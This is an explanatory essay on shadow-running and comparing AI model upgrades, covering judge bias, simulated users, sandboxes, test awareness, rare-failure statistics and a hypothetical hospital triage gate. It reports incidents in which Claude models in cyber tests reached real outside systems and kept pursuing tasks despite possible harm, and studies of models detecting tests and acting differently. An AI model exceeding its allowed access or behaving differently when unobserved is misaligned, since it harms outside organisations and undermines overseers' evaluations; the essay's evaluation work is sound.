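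A judge's random mistakes do less damage than a bias toward one model. Suppose the candidate's answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge identifies the better answer 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The candidate then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the comparisons. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the company needs nearly three times as many pairs, which it can easily collect. Now suppose the candidate is better in only 48% of pairs, and the judge makes the same random mistakes but is also biased toward the candidate's style, which adds five points to its share of wins. The candidate then wins about 54%, and collecting more pairs makes the company more confident in the wrong result.

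The best available check is to have experts compare a random sample of the same pairs and see whether the judge favors one side. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the check could miss a bias as large as the one in the example.

Some tasks do have outcomes to check against. A programmer can run tests on code, though the tests may miss faults. An insurer can compare a model's estimate of a claim with the eventual settlement, provided that the incumbent's estimate did not influence the settlement. A shop can check whether an agent left the right order in its database. A company should score such tasks separately, because they are the closest it will get to verification in the meteorologists' sense. But those scores don't show how well the candidate handles the rest of the work, and some outcomes stay hidden. For example, a bank can't observe whether the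 borrowers it refused would have repaid.

### What happens after the first different step

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken. The incumbent asks for a photo, the customer sends one, and the incumbent orders a replacement. The candidate, running in shadow, receives the same complaint but offers a choice between a refund and a replacement. The customer sees only the incumbent's request, so the next message is a photo, which doesn't answer the candidate's question. If the shop passes the photo to the candidate anyway, the candidate has to continue a conversation that never took place. If the shop also replaces the candidate's offer with the incumbent's request in the candidate's history, the conversation makes sense, but the shop doesn't learn whether the offer would have satisfied the customer sooner.

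Two agents almost always take different paths through a long task. If they choose differently at 5% of steps, they will follow the same path through a 20-step task 36% of the time, and through a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools.

Their replay of past conversations avoids the problem because the candidate writes only the next reply. This works fairly well for chat. Across 60 comparisons from three launches, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

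Replaying single steps hides errors that build up, because it puts the candidate back on the incumbent's path before each step. EMC's full-cycle runs of weather models don't do this. A support agent that grants slightly too much at every turn might look acceptable at each step and still give away far too much by the end.

Testers can have another language model play the user, so that the conversation follows from the candidate's own responses. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on the same retail tasks, such as returning an order. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded only if it left the shop's database in the correct state and told the customer everything required. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than many upgrades produce.

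The team then chose 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an average of 50%. With participants from the United States, it averaged 45.2%, which looks close. But the errors at different levels of difficulty partly cancelled out:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
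| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Chance explains some of the first gap, because the team classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it five times out of five, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

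Comparing two models also requires a simulated user that treats both alike. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults to test existing quality checks. Sets of checks from four earlier studies detected six, five, six and none of the faults. All four missed a simulated user instructed to favour one agent, and some of their overall scores were higher for users who approved broken work. The team's own set of checks detected all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults. It used these checks and 351 real sessions to evaluate six simulators, and none was best at all three things measured: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users in general, and keeping to the particular user's goals.

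Agents that use tools also need a simulated environment, usually a *sandbox*, which is a closed copy of the files and programs they would work with. For OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Williams and colleagues gave the model simulating the tools four aids: the results from the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where 50% would mean GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart.

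That is a good result, but it applies only to tasks whose files OpenAI could recover. The original run also becomes less useful as the candidate departs further from it, which is when a test is most informative. And a sandbox has no colleagues to complain if the candidate deletes a file they needed.

### Keeping a shadow agent from acting

If the incumbent and the candidate both refund a customer, the shop pays twice. The operator of a shadow agent therefore has to block every action that would change something outside the test. But an agent that has requested a refund needs a reply from the payment system before it can continue, so the operator has to make one up.

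Telling an agent that it is in a test doesn't contain it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It also faulted the models for tending to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and for continuing to pursue their tasks even when this could cause harm.

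These breaches also went unnoticed for some time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

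The models in these tests had instructions to break into a computer and lacked the safeguards of released versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a shadow agent for office work could do damage without breaking into anything. If it has the incumbent's passwords, one wrong setting might let it send real emails or make real payments.

The best protection is to give the agent no live passwords and to block outgoing connections with controls it can't change. Before each run, the operator should also try to connect to the outside from inside the sandbox, since a written configuration can be wrong. Monitoring adds further protection. In Anthropic's tests, its newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the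 three incidents it studied in depth. But these tests covered known failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier pre-release testing did not anticipate this one.

### When the candidate suspects a test

A language model may behave differently in a shadow run if it can tell that no one is acting on its output, whereas a weather model in a parallel run behaves the same either way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers can ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test, which measures its ability to tell, or they can count how often it mentions being tested unprompted.

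Recent models do well on the first measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models sort transcripts into tests and real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same kind of question, it recognized at least 98.9% of conventional tests and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution" made many of the tests recognizable.

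The next table shows how often models' reasoning included the possibility that they were being tested. The studies used different monitors and definitions, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| Material | Model | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | 0.018% |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | GPT-5.2 | 1.2–26.8% |
| Real coding tasks at OpenAI | Several | 0.76% |
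| Replay of such tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replay of such tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Using real traffic clearly reduces models' awareness of being tested in chat. On three different measures, awareness in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of awareness in real ones. The evidence is weaker for coding agents. Astra mentioned tests at about 13 times the rate found in the original tasks, but other models had carried out many of those tasks, and Astra may simply mention tests more often than they do. OpenAI gives more weight to a check in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from a pair. It picked Astra's replayed run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

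The earlier part of a replayed conversation may affect these results too. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All the models they compared rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with a different model did not remove this effect. How natural a replay seems to a candidate might therefore depend on which incumbent wrote the history.

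On the first message, a live shadow run of a chat model should be harder for the candidate to recognize as a test than any replay, because the candidate receives exactly what the incumbent receives. A shadow agent can notice more signs of a test, such as a payment system that always gives the same made-up reply.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested also misses some cases where they are aware of it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

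A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. When Anthropic recreated one of its cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since it was simulated, the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

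More realistic tests may not solve this for the most dangerous tasks. The UK institute's case study notes that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that worry evaluators, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. Shadow running can't help with those tasks either, because there is no real traffic to copy yet.

### Harms too rare to show up

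A shadow run with no serious failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If failures occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

| Independent cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
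|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 54,218 (OpenAI's replay of coding tasks) | 1 in 18,000 |
| 600,000 (30 days at 20,000 requests a day) | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In OpenAI's replay, neither Astra nor its predecessor received a highest-severity flag, which is for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. That is reassuring, but if agents carried out a million similar tasks a day, the result would be compatible with up to 55 of these actions daily.

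At 20,000 requests a day, a company would need 150 days to collect three million clean cases, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. These figures are optimistic because they assume independent cases and a perfect monitor. If the requests come in groups of ten closely similar ones, three million of them may provide only as much evidence as 300,000 independent cases. If the monitor notices only half of all failures, the company needs twice as many cases. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people will have to read 3,000 false alarms to confirm that the run was clean.

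Williams and colleagues suggest testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a certain harm can occur only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of the total. If 30,000 of those conversations produce no failure, the rate among them is below 1 in 10,000, and the overall rate is below 1 in a million. Sampling from all conversations would take 100 times as many cases to reach the same conclusion. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the harm can't occur elsewhere. The method also fails if the candidate can do something the incumbent couldn't, because past conversations may never give it the opportunity to do so.

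### Whose conversations a company may reuse

Shadow running sends a user's messages to a second system, which may store them, and evaluators may need to read the answers. OpenAI's replay of chats excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees, developers who use the models in their own products, and users who don't allow their messages to be used this way. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The researchers published only totals.

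These limits protect users but make the sample less representative. A law firm that uploads contracts through a business account would be excluded for both the uploads and the account type, even though its work may involve higher stakes than most chats. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as most representative of the filtered traffic. Removing personal details, as OpenAI did, can also change the task. If a patient's age is missing, for example, evaluators can't tell whether the model would have adjusted the dose for it.

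Outside researchers can use the older, less accurate WildChat conversations, whose contributors explicitly agreed to publication. A hospital or bank can instead run both models on its own systems and give the laboratory only the totals. The laboratory then learns how often the candidate failed, but its developers can't read the conversations that would help them find out why.

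## A parallel-running gate for high-stakes AI deployments

A hospital that uses a laboratory's language model has little say in how the laboratory tests new versions, but it can decide when to switch to one. The gate described here is a proposal for making that decision. It combines procedures that weather services, hospitals and banks already use, and it is not an existing standard. It has eight steps:

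1. freeze the candidate;
2. replay past cases through it;
3. run it in shadow;
4. grade its answers beside the incumbent's;
5. ask users and outsiders to evaluate it;
6. decide, using limits set in advance;
7. release it to a few users;
8. keep the incumbent available.

A hypothetical hospital receives 20,000 patient messages a week. An AI assistant sorts them into four queues: urgent, same-day call, routine and administrative. Nurses read urgent messages within the hour, but a routine message may wait three days. The assistant's developer now offers a new version of the model.

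This task suits parallel running because sorting takes one step, so the two models can't end up in different conversations the way agents do. A clinician can also tell the right queue from the message itself.

### Eight weeks of paired messages

The hospital has to freeze everything that affects the result, including the model's instructions and the retriever, the program that finds the patient's records for the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the queries that get worse results when a new retriever replaces an old one. If the hospital changed its retriever in week five, the first four weeks of results would come from a system it no longer uses.

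The replay uses messages from the past year, including those from a winter flu season and any known failures, such as a message about chest pain that sat in the routine queue for two days. The replay is quick, and a candidate that does badly goes no further.

The candidate then runs in shadow for eight weeks. It sorts the same live messages as the incumbent, but its answers go to a log that the nurses can't see. This produces 160,000 pairs of answers. If the models disagree on 6% of them, clinicians have 9,600 messages to grade, which takes 320 hours at two minutes each. The clinicians shouldn't know which model chose which queue. They also shouldn't know what later happened to the patient, since a nurse may have changed the outcome by calling promptly.

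Both models can also make the same mistake, so the clinicians need to grade a random sample of the 150,400 messages on which the models agreed. Grading 1,500 of these takes another 50 hours. If 30 are in the wrong queue, both models probably mis-sorted between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 150,400. These shared errors don't affect which model is better, but the hospital would miss them if it graded only the disagreements.

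### Counting the newly wrong answers

Suppose another system's accuracy rises from 90% to 92% after an upgrade. These could be the results for 100 cases:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 85 | 5 |
| Incumbent wrong | 7 | 3 |

The scorecard should list the five newly wrong cases separately, because staff have had no chance to learn to catch them. Suppose staff catch 60% of the kinds of errors they are used to seeing from the incumbent, but only 10% of errors of a new kind. They miss 4 of the incumbent's 10 errors. They miss 1.2 of the candidate's 3 old errors and 4.5 of its 5 new ones, or 5.7 in all, so the more accurate model does more harm at first. Once staff are used to the candidate and catch 60% of all its errors, they miss only 3.2.

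In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the team of person and system perform worse. They called an update *compatible* if it preserves what users have learned to rely on. One measure of compatibility is 100% minus the negative flip rate, here 94% (85 of 90). They found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

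Some newly wrong answers are due to chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked the old and new versions of two small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the new version did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with the new version reliably better on 15.3% and worse on 12.7%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. The evidence of losses is weaker for Qwen, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses.

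For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared one answer per question from each version. This comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Three answers per question were enough for a fairly reliable measurement. The hospital could likewise run both models three times on the disputed messages to see which errors are likely to recur, which would take computing time but none of the clinicians' time.

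Suppose the clinicians' grades come out like this:

| Disputed messages | All | Truly urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate right | 5,400 | 25 |
| Only the incumbent right | 3,600 | 40 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 600 | 5 |

The candidate sorts 1,800 more messages correctly, a gain of 1.1 percentage points, but it does worse on urgent messages, which matter most. If the two models were equally good at recognising urgent messages, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would still happen about 8% of the time. Eight weeks of data thus leave doubt about whether the candidate is worse on urgent messages, and the hospital should have decided beforehand how to handle that doubt. One reasonable rule is to fail the candidate if it gets fewer urgent messages right than the incumbent, even if chance could explain the difference.

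The hospital could still use the candidate by treating a message as urgent if either model marks it urgent. Suppose the incumbent alone marked 500 messages as urgent, including the 40 it got right. Nurses would then have about 63 more urgent messages a week to read than with the candidate alone, or two hours' work. The hospital can work out most of this arrangement's results from the existing log, which already contains both models' answers, but it would have to keep paying for both models.

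### Updates that preserve old answers

A developer can also train the candidate to make fewer new errors. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the incumbent got right

With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. A larger λ preserves more of the old answers but can reduce overall accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) eased this trade-off by tailoring the penalty to individual users. The improvement averaged about 20% and reached 300% for some users. However, a hospital that gave each nurse a personal version would have far more versions to test.

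*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several other methods that researchers have since developed. Developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, combine several models, or limit newly wrong answers during training. They can also keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers case by case. The paper adds the option of declining to answer, with a threshold set to limit how many previously correct answers are lost.

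*MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small additional component, called a compatibility adapter, for an updated language model. Cacioli reports that it reduced newly wrong answers by up to 40%. At least 60% remained, so a model trained this way needs the same gate.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that classifiers are most likely to get old cases wrong when an update adds categories. If the hospital's upgrade also added a fifth queue, for medication side effects, evaluators should check the other four for regressions.

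A hospital that rents a closed model can't retrain it, but it can send some messages back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this by returning the riskiest 10% of requests. In three cases, the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% of the newly wrong answers. But the old model also got wrong some requests that the new one would have answered correctly, so only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a coding test. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, and most of the signals require access to the model's internal workings, which customers of closed models don't have. The hospital's simpler rule, which treats a message as urgent if either model labels it urgent, avoids both problems.

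### Evaluation, decision and release

Before the decision, nurses from several clinics should rate a set of disputed messages without knowing which model assigned which queue. They may notice patterns that the grades don't show, such as a candidate that sends every message about a child to the urgent queue. Clinicians from another hospital should review a sample of the grades, since local staff may have come to accept how the incumbent sorts messages. If reviewers object, the hospital should record their reasons as well as the vote count.

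The team that bought and set up the assistant should not approve it, for the same reason that weather services separate developers from operators. A named person responsible for patient safety, such as the chief medical officer, could make the decision. If the laboratory repairs the candidate during the run, the hospital should repeat the tests that the repair could affect.

Next, one clinic that receives 1,000 messages a week could use the candidate for a month to learn how nurses respond to it, for example whether they stop checking the routine queue because the new version seems so good. The trial would be too small to test accuracy. The candidate newly misses about five urgent messages a week across the whole hospital, so the clinic would expect about one in the month.

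Before the full switch, staff should receive a list of the candidate's known new errors, with examples. After it, the incumbent should keep running in shadow for some months so that the hospital can compare the two systems and switch back quickly.

### The price of waiting

A shadow run also delays improvements. In the example, the candidate sorts 225 more messages correctly each week, so waiting eight weeks to switch means 1,800 more sorting errors. Some of those errors put patients' messages in a slower queue than they need.

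Waiting is harder to justify if the incumbent has a serious known flaw. Suppose it puts ten urgent Spanish messages a week into the routine queue, and a candidate fixes this but misses five other urgent messages a week that the incumbent catches. An eight-week parallel run would prevent 40 of the candidate's misses but allow 80 of the incumbent's. The hospital could have a nurse read every Spanish message during the run. If it doesn't have enough nurses, it should switch after a short test and keep the incumbent in shadow so that the comparison continues. The hospital should measure the incumbent's flaw before deciding to switch early, because a supplier can describe almost any upgrade as urgent.

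The computing needed to sort 160,000 short messages twice costs little, but the 370 hours of grading come to 46 hours a week, more than one full-time clinician's workload. The hospital could reduce the grading time by grading every disagreement that involves the urgent queue and only a random quarter of the rest.

AI laboratories also release models faster than a hospital can test them, but the hospital doesn't have to test every version. It could upgrade once or twice a year, as weather services do, and compare the latest version with the one in use. This works only if the old version remains available. If the hospital got only Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice before the old version was retired, an eight-week run would leave four days for the remaining grading, the decision and the trial in one clinic. Hospitals would need contracts that guarantee a longer overlap, perhaps six months.

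Competition makes this harder for the laboratories themselves. A weather service that delays an upgrade keeps its users, but a laboratory that waits two months may lose customers to a faster rival. Publishing its newly wrong answers would also help rivals' sales staff. There is some evidence of time pressure in testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. Large customers could change these incentives by refusing to switch without paired results, which would give an advantage to any laboratory that supplied those results.

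### The laboratory or the hospital

A laboratory can test a candidate on far more conversations than any customer has, and it can repair the faults it finds. It can also measure dangers that no single customer could, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it earns money from releases, usually doesn't know what happened after an answer, and has to choose one model for everyone. A version that writes better code but sorts urgent messages slightly worse may be a good upgrade for most customers and a bad one for this hospital.

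The hospital knows which errors matter and can test on messages that it may not be allowed to share. Regressions would affect its own patients, so it has a strong reason to look for them. Its main weaknesses are a lack of money and expertise. If fifty hospitals each repeated the example's grading, together they would use 18,500 clinician hours on one upgrade.

The deploying organisation should therefore decide whether to switch models for its own use, while the laboratory keeps a separate gate for severe risks. The laboratory should also supply a frozen version, its own comparison of the two models and enough time to test. Small hospitals could share the work by grading a common set of messages, so that each tests only its local differences. Shared results would miss some problems, such as errors that arise when a rural clinic's patients describe symptoms in unusual ways, so each hospital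 would still need a short shadow run.

### Legal requirements in 2026

None of the main AI laws and commitments of 2026 appears to require a laboratory to compare a new model with the one it replaces. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. It obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a laboratory that promised a parallel run in its framework would have to carry it out. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws mainly concern severe risks, so a hospital's mis-sorted messages would usually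 fall outside them.

The EU comes closest to a comparison. Developers can sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators but can claim an exemption if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers of such models can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports.

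The comparison is therefore optional, but making it reduces the amount of outside testing required. The reference model doesn't have to be the incumbent. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models being trained at the same time, in which case evidence that Opus is safe could also cover Sonnet.

US President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that developers can choose whether to take part. The review can last as long as some weather services' final parallel runs, but it covers only national security risks.

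OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House accord on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing them. The commitments cover internal controls, oversight staff, outside evaluation and review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies later accepted. By 31 December 2026, each must form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a company could include a comparison with the incumbent system in them.
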